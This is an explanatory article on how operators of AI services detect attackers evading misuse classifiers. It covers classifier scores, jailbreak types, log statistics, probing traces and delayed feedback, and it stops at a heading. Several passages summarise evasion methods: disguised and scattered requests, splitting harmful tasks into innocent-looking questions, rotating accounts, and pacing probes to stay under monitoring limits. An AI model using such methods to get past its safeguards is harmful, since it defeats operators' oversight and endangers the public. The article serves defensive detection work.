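# How operators detect that attackers have learned to evade a deployed AI misuse classifier

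## Misuse classifiers and what it means to evade one

A misuse classifier is an automated detector that scores a service's traffic for forbidden use and blocks or flags anything that scores above a threshold. Mail providers use them to catch spam, and banks use them to catch fraud. The companies behind large language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use them to catch requests for help with weapons or with breaking into computers. The operator is the company or body that runs both the service and its classifier.

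Once a classifier is deployed, the people whose messages it blocks change what they send, and eventually some of it passes. The classifier doesn't flag the messages it misses, so an operator has to learn of the failure from some other source and distinguish it from several other failures that look much the same from the outside.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier scores each item (an email, a payment, a conversation) by how closely it resembles known misuse, and flags items that score above a threshold the operator chooses. Each decision is a hit (misuse that the classifier flags), a miss or false negative (misuse that it lets through), a false alarm or false positive (a harmless item that it flags), or a correct pass (a harmless item that it lets through). Recall is the share of misuse that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless traffic that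 it flags. Prevalence is the share of all traffic that is misuse, caught or not.

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues at the University of Washington tested a standard statistical spam filter on mail from a linguistics list. The mail included 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages, a spam prevalence of 16.6%. The filter caught 387 of the spam messages and missed 94, for a recall of about 80%. It flagged two legitimate messages, a false positive rate below 0.1%.

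The threshold followed from the price that the researchers put on each kind of error. Their filter flagged a message when the odds that it was spam exceeded this ratio:

(value of a correct pass − value of a false alarm) / (value of a hit − value of a miss)

With correct decisions worth 1, a miss worth −1 and a false alarm worth −10, the ratio is 11/2, so the filter required odds of 5.5 to 1. With a false alarm worth −1,000, it required odds of about 500 to 1. The higher threshold cut false alarms from two to one and raised misses from 94 to 165. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so an operator needs a better classifier to reduce both.

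Unlike spam, serious misuse of a language model is probably very rare, which makes missed cases hard to find. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten million conversations contain 100 cases of serious misuse, and that the classifier catches 90 of them and flags one conversation in 2,000 overall. It then flags 5,000 conversations, of which 4,910 are harmless. The other 9,995,000 conversations, the allowed traffic, contain ten cases of misuse, or about one in a million. A team of reviewers can read all the flagged conversations, but no team can read all the allowed traffic, which is where any misuse that evaded the classifier would be.

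### The spammer's reply

The 94 misses above came from spammers who had done nothing to evade this particular filter. Dalvi and colleagues then modeled the filter and the spammer as two players, each with gains and losses, who respond to each other's moves.

Their filter added up the evidence from each word in a message, which raised or lowered the odds that the message was spam. To evade the filter, a spammer had to close the gap between the message's total and the threshold. In the model, the spammer gains value from a delivered message but loses some with each change, because an advertisement that is disguised too thoroughly stops selling anything. The spammer looks for the changes that close the gap with the smallest loss, and sends the altered message only if that loss is less than the value of delivery. In the experiments, a delivered message was worth 20 units and each added word subtracted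 one, so the spammer could add fewer than about 20 words per message. When the simulated spammer padded messages with innocent words, the number of spam messages that the filter missed rose from 94 to 481, which was all of the spam.

A revised filter also estimated, for every message that looked innocent, how likely it was to be spam that had been disguised. Misses fell back to 93, with no false alarms. The recovery was less complete against a spammer who replaced words with synonyms, where misses fell from 408 to 164.

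These results assume that each side knows the other's costs and methods exactly. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called the attacker's perfect knowledge unrealistic and asked instead how an attacker learns enough about a filter to beat it. That question is more useful for detection, because an attacker who has to learn by trying may leave a trail of attempts. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, an overview that draws on his work against abuse at Google, wrote that adversaries constantly probe classifiers with new inputs. *Adversarial classification* (2018), a later paper on the same kind of game, gives a similar example of payment fraudsters who find that one huge transaction attracts attention and switch to many small ones.

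Dalvi and colleagues also ran their game for more rounds, and in the word-padding version the players never reached a stable strategy. The classifier came to treat the spammer's padding words as suspicious, so the spammer dropped them. After a while the classifier treated those words as innocent again, which made them useful as padding. The simulated players were crude, but the result suggests that if an operator retrains a classifier only on recent traffic, a bypass that stopped working last year may start working again.

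### Classifiers around a language model

Developers train a language model to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers as a separate barrier. An input classifier checks the user's request. An output classifier checks the answer as the model produces it, and an exchange classifier checks the answer together with the request. When a classifier flags possible misuse, the operator can cut the answer off or, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5, pass the request to a less capable model.

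Anthropic has published the most detailed current design. Its first version, from early 2025, paired an input classifier with an output classifier. Both were trained on synthetic examples that a language model wrote from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden content. Dark Reading's *'Constitutional Classifiers' Technique Mitigates GenAI Jailbreaks* reports that in the company's tests, 86% of attacks succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two families of attack that still got through. One scattered the request across harmless-looking text, and the other disguised the answer so that it made sense only when read with the question.

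An exchange classifier sees both halves, which makes such disguises harder, but the first one that the team built cost 50% more computing than the older pair. The final design therefore works in two stages:

- A linear probe scores every exchange. The probe is a weighted sum over the numbers that the guarded model computes internally anyway, so it costs almost nothing to run.
- When the probe's score passes a threshold, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, a second classifier examines the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the second classifier's.

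The first stage does not refuse queries on its own, so the operator can set its threshold low and tolerate many false alarms there. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in shadow mode throughout December 2025, scoring real traffic without acting on the scores. The system flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with the 0.38% that the first version had refused.

Anthropic tested the system by having red-teamers try to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one "high-risk vulnerability", which the team defines as an attack that gets answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Red-teamers had found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the previous generation of classifiers. All the researchers work at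 Anthropic, and one success is too few to estimate a rate reliably. With a second, the final design would have done slightly worse than the two intermediate designs it replaced. The team also discloses that expert attackers outside the paid programme broadly defeated one of those intermediate designs, using substantial effort and automated tools.

Disguise has a drawback for these attackers, as it had for the spammer. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of hard science questions, and it answered 74.2% correctly. When they wrapped the questions in two of the disguises that attackers had used, accuracy fell to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. An attacker who gets past the classifier may therefore receive a worse answer, though the gap between the two figures suggests that there are disguises that reduce accuracy less.

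Other operators have built similar systems. According to the same team, OpenAI first runs a light filter that recognises sensitive topics, then runs a more compute-intensive classifier only on what the filter flags. Google's engineers report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash detect requests for help with cyberattacks using far less compute than a second language model would need.

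### The safety margin

An operator can deliberately lower the threshold so that the classifier also blocks requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this range of requests the safety margin. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The company sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups: prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware; high-risk dual use, such as developing exploits; low-risk dual use, such as finding software flaws that other tools can already find; and benign work, such as debugging. The classifiers should block the first two groups completely. The margin covers much of the third and catches some of the fourth by mistake.

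With a lower threshold, an attacker has to disguise a dangerous request more heavily to get it past the classifier. Making the request look somewhat more innocent may only move it from the dangerous zone into the margin, where the classifier still blocks it.

A classifier that blocks broadly also blocks honest users. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and in August 2026 it released a retrained classifier with more detailed exceptions for ordinary health and study questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related blocks fell by about 85% in the company's own testing. After such an update, the classifier allows many requests it used to block, even if no attacker has done anything. An operator comparing traffic before and after the update has to account for its own changes before suspecting evasion.

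### Jailbreaks, narrow and universal

A bypass is a repeatable way of getting forbidden use past a classifier. For language models, the usual word is "jailbreak", which most writers use more broadly. Kumari's *Explained* cites Microsoft's definition of a jailbreak as a technique that makes an AI system's safeguards fail, whatever those safeguards are. That definition includes persuading a model not to refuse, even if a classifier still blocks the forbidden use.

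Jailbreaks differ in how much harmful behaviour they unlock. Anthropic distinguishes a minor jailbreak, which gets a request only into the safety margin, from a narrow harmful one, which unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak works on most forbidden requests in a domain. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's tests at the UK AI Security Institute, likens it to a recipe that a user can apply repeatedly throughout a long harmful project, unlike a trick that once made the model say something toxic. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has drafted a framework that rates this property from zero to three. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, zero means that the jailbreak works for only one action or target, and three means that it carries over to at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack.

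Whether an attack counts as a universal jailbreak depends on the cut-off. Cunningham and colleagues define one in a footnote as a jailbreak that consistently works on a majority of the target questions, but their headline finding is that no attack got answers to all eight. The single high-risk vulnerability in their final system got answers to at least six, so it arguably meets the footnote's definition. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, requires a universal jailbreak to work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models and found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimated that finding one with its tools would cost an attacker more than $14,000. An attack that worked in every domain on xAI's Grok 4.5 cost $58.

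FAR.AI warns that it tested only a representative set of attacks and held some back. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes a counterexample, a universal jailbreak that obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. Davies said in December 2025 that his team had broken every frontier system it had tested, although the time needed for some models had grown from ten minutes to seven hours within half a year. More recent figures from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that one attempt breaks the chemical-weapons safeguards at 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were fully independent, which they surely are not, at least one of fifty attempts at 1.4% would succeed about half the time. Operators should therefore expect that someone will get through, and that many of those who do will have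 failed often before.

### What counts as adaptive evasion

Adaptive evasion is misuse that a classifier misses because the attacker changed the content in response to the classifier. The classifier must also have been running on the traffic in question, and the content must have been within its scope. If any of these conditions is not met, the operator has a different problem.

An ordinary miss lacks the fourth condition. Google's engineers found that probes trained on short texts did badly on long ones. Such a probe will miss a forbidden request that someone pastes into a long document for convenience, even though that person has not adapted to anything. An ordinary miss can become a bypass if an attacker notices that long inputs pass.

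Drift is a change in what people send that is unrelated to the classifier. Among honest users, it might come from a new product or a topic in the news, and it mostly causes false alarms. Dalvi and colleagues point out that methods for coping with drift allow the data to change over time, but not as "a function of the classifier itself". They also tested a milder change by training the filter on one collection of mail and running it on another. The results were only marginally worse, whereas the deliberate padding had let every spam message through. Two small mail collections prove little in general, but the contrast fits the idea that changes designed to evade a classifier do far more damage than drift.

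A coverage gap is traffic that the classifier does not run on, such as a contractor's account that is not routed through it, or traffic that the operator did not build it to catch. Anthropic lists fraud without a cyber element, cheating in games and CAPTCHA solving as outside the scope of Fable 5's cyber classifiers, though other classifiers cover some of this. Scope can also have a lower limit. When Anthropic introduced its weapons safeguards in May 2025, it said they were not meant to withhold single, commonly available facts or to stop jailbreaks that were not universal. Wholly new kinds of abuse often begin in a coverage gap. Bursztein recalls that when the bitcoin price rose in 2017, a wave of people began mining cryptocurrency on Google's cloud machines at other people's expense. They were drawn by the price and were not reacting to a classifier.

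A model may comply with a request that the classifier still blocks. SecurityWeek reported a dispute of this kind over Fable 5. A researcher claimed a jailbreak, and an Anthropic spokesperson replied that the method only got the model past its own refusals, while independent classifiers kept running against the most serious uses. If the company's account is right, the method did not get past the classifiers.

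The distinctions matter because the remedies differ.

| What happened | Condition that fails | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary miss | Nobody adapted | Add such cases to the training data, or lower the threshold |
| Drift among honest users | No misuse, and nobody adapted | Retrain on recent traffic and check the false positive rate |
| Coverage gap | Classifier absent, or content out of scope | Extend the classifier or build another |
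| Model complies, classifier blocks | Nothing got through | Improve the model's training; leave the classifier alone |
| Adaptive evasion | None | Repair the classifier against the method, search for others who used it, and watch for the next change |

A harder case is a newcomer who copies a bypass from a public forum and succeeds at the first try, without probing the classifier. Such copying is probably common, because The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* notes that some jailbreaks circulate widely online while their finders hoard others, and Bursztein describes underground services that customers pay to make malicious files undetectable. Someone still shaped the newcomer's request to get past the classifier, so it makes sense to count it as adaptive evasion. The fourth condition then concerns the history of the content, not the sender's state of mind.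 The classifier needs the same repair as before, but the newcomer's account holds no trail of failed attempts, and closing the account achieves little once the bypass is public.

Slang is harder to distinguish from evasion. Sellers of a forbidden product may start using a new name for it simply because their customers do. The classifier's recall falls just as it would under attack, but nobody is reacting to the classifier, so routine retraining on fresh examples should work until the language changes again. Under adaptive evasion, the same retraining would prompt a new code word. As a rough test, wording that changes soon after each classifier update, and only on services that use the classifier, suggests evasion. A code word invented to evade the classifier may also spread to people who think it is the ordinary name, and operators do best to treat such a word as a copied bypass.

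A deliberately disguised request may get past a running classifier but reach only the safety margin. What came through is probably harmless, so it isn't misuse and doesn't meet the definition of evasion. Anthropic places every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June 2026 in this class, including the one from Amazon researchers that preceded the model's suspension. The operator should still test whether the same method also works for harmful requests, though this is less urgent than closing a proven hole. Because the operator both sets the margin and judges what falls inside it, and has an obvious interest in the answer, an outside opinion is more valuable here than elsewhere.

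How long a bypass stays open depends first on the time to detection, which runs from the first use of the bypass until the operator learns of it. Five sources of evidence can shorten this time. The classifier's own log may contain traces of probing, such as a run of blocked requests followed by a similar one that passes. Users, researchers and other outsiders report bypasses they have found or seen in use. Quality reviewers check a sample of the classifier's decisions, especially its decisions to allow, against careful labels. An offline monitor, a slower and stronger classifier, checks stored traffic after the response has been sent. Clustering groups similar accounts or conversations, which can reveal patterns that aren't visible in any single one.

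## What the classifier's own log can and cannot show

A misuse classifier's log normally holds a score, a decision, an account and a time for every item that the classifier checks. The easiest figure to watch is the number of flags per day, which has two parts:

flags = misuse × recall + harmless traffic × false positive rate

The operator knows the total traffic and the number of flags, but not how much of the traffic was misuse or what share of that misuse the classifier caught. A fall in flags may therefore mean that attackers have given up, or that they have learned to evade the classifier.

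### One fall, two explanations

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a service handles 10 million conversations a day, 1,000 of which are misuse. With a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.05%, the classifier flags 900 cases of misuse and about 5,000 harmless conversations, for a total of about 5,900 flags a day. Then the daily total falls to about 5,600.

| | Before | Recall falls to 60% | Misuse falls by a third |
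|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 1,000 | 1,000 | 667 |
| Hits | 900 | 600 | 600 |
| False alarms | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Flags | 5,900 | 5,600 | 5,600 |
| Misses | 100 | 400 | 67 |

The classifier now misses 400 cases a day if attackers have found a bypass that cuts recall to 60%, but only 67 if a third of the misuse has stopped.

Reading every flagged conversation wouldn't settle the question, because reviewers would find about 600 real cases either way. It would only rule out a drop in the false positive rate as the explanation. If that rate fell from 0.05% to 0.047%, there would also be 300 fewer flags, but reviewers would still find 900 real cases.

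A steady flag count isn't reassuring either, because a bypass that works may attract more use. If misuse rose to 1,500 cases a day while recall fell to 60%, the classifier would again catch 900 cases and raise about 5,900 flags, but misses would have grown from 100 to 600.

The count is close to useless for the rarest kinds of misuse. If only 100 of the 10 million conversations were misuse, the same loss of recall would remove 30 flags out of about 5,100. Chance alone would move that count by about 70 from one day to the next.

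### Selective labels

Reviewers normally read little besides what the classifier flags, so items it doesn't flag rarely get a careful label. This is called the selective labels problem. Banks have it too, because they learn whether an applicant will repay only if they make the loan.

In the example, once recall has fallen to 60%, reviewers confirm 600 cases a day and never see the other 400. An operator who measured recall on the reviewed items alone would get 100%, because the classifier flagged all of them.

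Retraining on these labels preserves the classifier's blind spot. If the operator treats everything unflagged as harmless, a month of traffic adds 12,000 cases of successful misuse to the training data, all labeled harmless, and the classifier learns to treat the attackers' disguise as a sign of legitimate use. If the operator leaves unflagged items out, the classifier improves only against attackers who haven't adopted the disguise.

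Freeman (2018), in *You Can't Just Turn the Crank*, a talk on fighting fake accounts, phishing and spam at Facebook and LinkedIn, listed obtaining good labels among the main obstacles to using machine learning for this work. He also asked how to keep models from "forgetting the past", which happened to the simulated spam filter when it began treating old padding words as innocent again.

Operators can address the log's limits by adding labels that don't depend on the classifier's own flags. In a plan from October 2024, Anthropic said it would update its classifiers with data from slower monitoring, incident response, a bug bounty and red-teaming. Reviewers can also label a random sample of allowed traffic.

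### Eleven months without a flag

The discussion so far assumes that the classifier was running. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a periodic assessment of the dangers of the company's models, disclosed a case in which the classifier was not running.

Anthropic pays outside contractors to converse with its models and rate the answers. Its blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on any of the contractors' traffic from May 2025, when the company first deployed models with these classifiers, until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that this traffic included roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors had no screening that would have stopped even a low-level malicious actor.

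The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging of flags, so nothing the classifiers would have caught reached a reviewer. This was a coverage gap rather than evasion by the contractors, but on a chart of flags it would have looked the same as eleven months without misuse.

The gap was harder to notice because it opened on the day the safeguards launched, so there was no drop in flags to investigate. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the problem after publishing its previous risk report in February 2026. That report had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic received an outside tip in April 2026, but it concerned a separate incident in which a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key for models outside their assigned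 work.

Anthropic had planned for this kind of failure in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), published in the month the gap began. The company promised regular checks that the safeguards worked consistently across its products. In a footnote, it added that if the output classifiers went down and the model therefore answered harmful queries, it would consider this worse than a period in which a universal jailbreak was available. It expected such events to be rare.

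Anthropic had kept the transcripts, so it could search them afterwards. A later model, Claude Sonnet 5, checked every message that people had sent during the period and marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

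That conclusion comes from the company that made the mistake, and it depends on how much Sonnet 5 would have missed. But the company also said the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", and it raised its February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low".

Counting flags could have exposed the gap early. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, 133 million exchanges should produce about 66,500 false alarms even if nobody asks for anything dangerous. Contractors' conversations differ from the public's, so the true figure might be well above or below that, but it is very unlikely to be zero. An operator can count flags separately for each route into the model and investigate any route that has none, because even false alarms show that the classifier is running. It can also regularly send known forbidden requests through every route and confirm that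 each one is flagged.

The blogger thezvi (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that if someone told him they had bypassed the classifiers, he would see a good chance that they had avoided them entirely and hadn't needed a jailbreak. An operator should therefore check that the classifier was running before looking for inputs disguised to fool it.

### Scores just below the threshold

The scores contain more information than the flags. If the log keeps the score of every item, including those the classifier allowed, operators can sometimes distinguish attackers who have left from those who are evading the classifier.

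An attacker has a reason to stop changing a request as soon as it passes the classifier, because further disguise weakens an advertisement or degrades the model's answer. Misuse that used to score just above the threshold should therefore start to score just below it. Bank investigators look for the same pattern in cash deposits slightly below the amount a bank must report.

Suppose the threshold in the earlier example is 0.90, and that 8,000 conversations a day normally score between 0.85 and 0.90. Flags would fall by 300 a day if the attackers behind 300 daily cases left, or if those cases began scoring just below the threshold. The count between 0.85 and 0.90 would stay at about 8,000 in the first case and rise to about 8,300 in the second. Chance alone would move a count of 8,000 by about 90, so an extra 300 should stand out if traffic is otherwise stable.

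Comparing all of this month's scores with last month's would miss the change. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard way to compare two sets of measurements, finds the largest gap between their cumulative curves. With 10 million scores in each set, that gap must exceed about 0.06 percentage points to be significant at the usual 5% level. Moving 300 conversations shifts the curve by only 0.003 points. Harmless changes, such as students returning in September, can easily shift it by more than 0.06. Testing only the narrow band of scores where the operator expects evasion to appear works better.

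Honest users also produce many scores just below the blocking threshold. When the classifier blocks a harmless question, the user will often rephrase it until it passes, and a wide safety margin makes this more common. Updating the classifier also shifts the scores. To separate that effect from a change in user behaviour, the operator can run the old and new versions on the same stored conversations and compare the results.

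Crowding just under the threshold is good evidence of a problem. The larger weakness of this check is that a successful bypass can score well below the threshold, so a lack of crowding is only weak evidence of safety. An attacker who sees only "blocked" or "allowed" can't aim for a particular score, and a disguise that works may give the request a score typical of ordinary traffic. In a two-stage design such as Anthropic's, about 94% of traffic is scored only by the first stage, which uses less compute and is less accurate than the second.

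### Adding up small shortfalls

Daily counts are noisy. An operator that reacts only to sharp drops will miss a modest fall that persists, but reacting to every dip will waste its reviewers' time. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) method can detect a small, lasting fall by adding up daily deviations until their total crosses a threshold. Factories have used it since the 1950s to notice when a machine goes slightly out of adjustment.

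To detect a fall in flags, the operator calculates a running total each day:

S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + expected flags − actual flags − k)

The allowance k absorbs ordinary variation. The total S resets to zero whenever it would become negative, so a run of good days can't offset later bad ones. When S exceeds a limit h, the operator investigates.

Suppose the service expects 5,900 flags a day and the count normally varies by about 150. A common choice is to set k at half that variation (75) and h at five times it (750). In the run below, the fall begins on day 3.

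| Day | Flags | Shortfall | Shortfall − 75 | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,960 | −60 | −135 | 0 |
| 2 | 5,840 | 60 | −15 | 0 |
| 3 | 5,700 | 200 | 125 | 125 |
| 4 | 5,590 | 310 | 235 | 360 |
| 5 | 5,650 | 250 | 175 | 535 |
| 6 | 5,520 | 380 | 305 | 840 |

The total passes the limit on day 6, the fourth day of the fall. A rule that reacted only to days with fewer than 5,450 flags, which is three times the usual variation below normal, would not have reacted. If nothing had changed and the counts varied independently around 5,900, this CUSUM would raise a false alarm only about once in two and a half years. Real traffic also varies with weekends and holidays, so the expected figure should come from comparable days.

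Attackers who learn slowly are harder to detect. In this example, a shortfall of less than 75 a day falls within the allowance, so recall could gradually fall from 90% to 83% without the total building up. Recalculating the expected count every week from recent traffic makes the problem worse, because each week's slightly lower count becomes the new baseline. A fixed reference period avoids this, but the operator has to reset it after every deliberate change to the classifier.

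CUSUM can detect a change in a figure but not its cause, so an alarm on the flag count could mean either that attackers have left or that they have learned to evade the classifier. It is more useful to run the same calculation on the number of conversations scoring just below the threshold, with the signs reversed because evasion would make that number rise. If it rises while flags fall, attackers leaving becomes a much less likely explanation.

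### Traces of learning

Attackers probe classifiers, so an operator should look at sequences of requests as well as daily totals. Lowd and Meek (2005) studied attackers who can send test messages and see which ones pass. They showed that, for filters that add up weighted evidence, the number of tests needed to find a nearly optimal disguise grows only moderately with the number of features the filter uses. This helps the attacker, but the filter's log also records each test.

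*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) uses those entries to defend image classifiers. An attacker typically submits one picture repeatedly with tiny alterations. The detector stores past queries and measures how close each new one is to its nearest neighbours among them. An ordinary user's pictures differ a good deal from one another, so a dense group of near-copies suggests that somebody is looking for a way to evade the classifier. The paper also describes a countermeasure, in which the attacker transforms the queries so that they no longer look alike.

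With language models, an operator can compare requests by meaning as well as by wording. Near-copies alone are weak evidence of evasion, because ordinary business software may send the same template thousands of times a day with one name changed. A more specific sign is that the classifier blocks a request and then passes a reworded version from the same account.

A blocked request followed by a reworded one that gets through is usually innocent. In the running example, the classifier blocks 5,000 harmless conversations and 900 harmful ones every day. If 30% of the honest users and 10% of the attackers reword their request and succeed, the log gains 1,500 harmless pairs and 90 harmful ones a day, so about 94% of the pairs would be false leads. Longer runs of rewording should be better evidence of an attack, since few people with an innocent question will rephrase it forty times.

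These sequences are worth the effort because each ends with a request that the classifier allowed, and the blocked requests before it indicate what the user wanted. Reviewers can use those earlier blocks to find the allowed request among ten million conversations. If a reviewer confirms that it was misuse, the operator has a labelled miss, which is otherwise very hard to get because of the selective labels problem.

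### How much effort a bypass takes

An attacker who needs more attempts to bypass a classifier leaves a longer trail in its log. Anthropic measured the effort a bypass takes in a public challenge where participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model behind an early version of its classifiers. According to the Anthropic safeguards report, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, and four of them got past on all eight. Each of the four needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50.

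A method that worked on some questions did not easily carry over to the rest. After getting seven answers, the participants still needed at least three more hours of active work to get the eighth. On the sixth question, they went through at least 40 rounds of feedback from an automatic grader, which compared each answer with a list of required details.

The number of attempts can only be guessed. The red-teamers in Cunningham and colleagues' later tests averaged about 114 attempts an hour, which would add up to nearly 3,800 over 33 hours. If the classifier blocked most of them, a rule that flagged any account with 100 blocked requests would alert the operator within the first hour or two.

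It is hard to judge real attackers from the challenge. The participants had no reason to hide and plenty of reason to keep trying on one account. They also had the grader, whereas a real attacker must work out alone whether an answer about chemistry is correct, which probably makes the search longer. But Anthropic warns that its deployed classifiers are smaller than the ones in the challenge and have to produce fewer false alarms, so they may be easier to beat. Anthropic also ran the challenge and reported the results itself. All 339 participants got past the classifiers on at least one question, so the figures of 33 and 50 hours are for a broad bypass, not a narrow one.

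Operators can use known attackers to test a detector of probing. Anthropic says it runs its monitoring on the systems used in its bug bounty to see how well the monitoring identifies people who get past the defences. Because the company knows who those people are, it can count the ones the monitoring misses.

### Attackers who leave little trace

An attacker can avoid blocks from the start by never asking for anything that looks dangerous. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much help someone can get by splitting a harmful task into questions that each seem innocent. From 4,800 candidate questions they kept 50 on biology. Strong models agreed on the answers, carefully trained models refused to answer, and weak models usually answered incorrectly.

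When asked directly, OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the questions correctly, because it refused nearly all of them. The best of four conventional jailbreaks raised this to 18.7%. Splitting the questions raised it to 45.3%, or 50.6% when the researchers trained a small model to do the splitting. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro refused less, and conventional jailbreaks reached 88.7% on it, compared with at most 82% for splitting. Attackers therefore have the most to gain from splitting on services with the strictest safeguards.

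The researchers also compared the prompts using the internal representations of a small open model. Conventional jailbreaks lay close to questions that models refuse, while the split questions lay mostly among harmless ones. The more pieces a task was split into, the more harmless they appeared. An attacker who splits tasks this way leaves no run of blocked requests and probably no cluster of scores just under the threshold.

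Brown and colleagues cite a threat report by Nimmo and colleagues on people who applied for remote jobs under false identities. These applicants used language models at every stage of recruitment, for example to draft cover letters and answer interview questions, and no single request of that kind is suspicious.

Brown and colleagues propose "stateful" defences, which keep a record of each user's past requests and answers and judge the whole record together. They find these defences promising but acknowledge that an attacker may rotate between several accounts, and the defences can work only with stable ones. The operator may then see the pattern only by grouping related accounts.

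Detecting attackers across many requests also requires the operator to keep the records. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic is moving toward keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly for this purpose. The company says it caught several attackers with stolen accounts or keys only because it looked across many requests over time. Customers who have paid for a service that keeps no data will lose that option, and ai.rud.is expects some in heavily regulated industries to leave.

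Thirty days of logs may not be enough. Anthropic assumes in its threat model that a weapons project needs dozens of queries over weeks or months. An attacker who spread 33 hours of probing over three months would spend only 22 minutes a day on it. An attacker could also divide the work among accounts. With 200 accounts, 3,800 attempts over a month come to less than one per account per day, and any limit low enough to catch that would also catch honest users.

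Attackers can also develop a bypass by probing another company's model, or they can copy or buy one. If the bypass works on the operator's model, the operator's log contains only the finished version, and the operator has to learn of it from other evidence.

When probing stops, the log doesn't show why, just as it doesn't show why flags fall. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, describes a user at a military research institute who asked Claude in May 2026 to draft a grant application for work on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Anthropic's classifiers flagged the request and Claude refused it. The user then tried to reach less restricted models through VPNs, services that hide where a connection comes from. If an account stops sending requests after a block, its owner may have given up, opened a new account or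 moved to another model.

### Delaying the answer

Probing works because the attacker learns the result of each attempt immediately. Freeman asked how anti-abuse teams can "stop adversaries from learning our classifiers." One answer is to delay the feedback. A social network that detects a fake account can let the registration go through and close the account a few days later, together with many others. The attacker then doesn't know which features led to the accounts' detection, or whether the latest change of tactics helped.

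The delay can slow an attacker's trial and error. Forty rounds fit into an afternoon if each answer takes a few minutes, but they take forty days if answers come once a day. An attacker with many accounts can shorten this by testing several variations at once, but that leaves more near-copies in the log for the operator to find. During the delay, attackers who don't know that the operator has detected them are likely to keep using the same method, which gives the operator more examples to train on.

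Delaying action against detected accounts lets them do harm in the meantime. That may be tolerable for spam or fake profiles, and the operator can limit the damage by quietly showing their messages to fewer people. Delay is much harder to accept for a language model, because the dangerous answer is itself the harm, and closing the account later can't take back instructions for a weapon. The answer also immediately shows the attacker whether the request passed.

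A language-model operator can delay everything except the block. It can suspend accounts in batches and leave out of its refusals which classifier acted and how high the score was. It can also take less drastic measures. Leong reports that Anthropic has restricted some suspicious accounts to older, less capable models. When refusals are vague, honest users can't tell what was wrong with a harmless question and have to guess at a better wording. Their guesses add to the innocent rewording in the log that the operator has to search through to find attackers.

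## Reports from users, researchers and other outsiders

An operator may hear about a bypass from someone else even when its own logs show no trace of one. On a mail service or a social network, the report usually comes from the recipient, who sees the messages the classifier let through and can judge them using information the classifier doesn't have. For example, a classifier may allow a message about a missed delivery, but a recipient who hasn't ordered anything knows it is a scam.

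A recipient's report is independent evidence because people and classifiers make different mistakes. Readers often recognize an advertisement that was disguised to get past the filter, because it still has to make sense to them.

### What reports add to the log

The number of reports per day has two parts, as the number of flags does:

reports = misses × share of misses reported + harmless messages × share reported by mistake

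In the earlier example, operators could not tell from the log whether recall had fallen or a third of the misuse had stopped. Suppose the ten million items are messages between people, where recipients report one in ten of the harmful messages the classifier misses and mistakenly report one in 100,000 harmless messages.

| | Before | Recall falls to 60% | Misuse falls by a third |
|---|---|---|---|
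| Flags | 5,900 | 5,600 | 5,600 |
| Misses | 100 | 400 | 67 |
| Correct reports | 10 | 40 | 7 |
| Mistaken reports | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| All reports | 110 | 140 | 107 |

Flags fall by the same amount whether attackers have found a bypass or left. Reports barely change if attackers have left, but rise from 110 to 140 a day if they have found a bypass. Chance alone would move a count of 110 by about 10 from day to day, so the rise should be noticeable within a day or two.

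### From a report to a label

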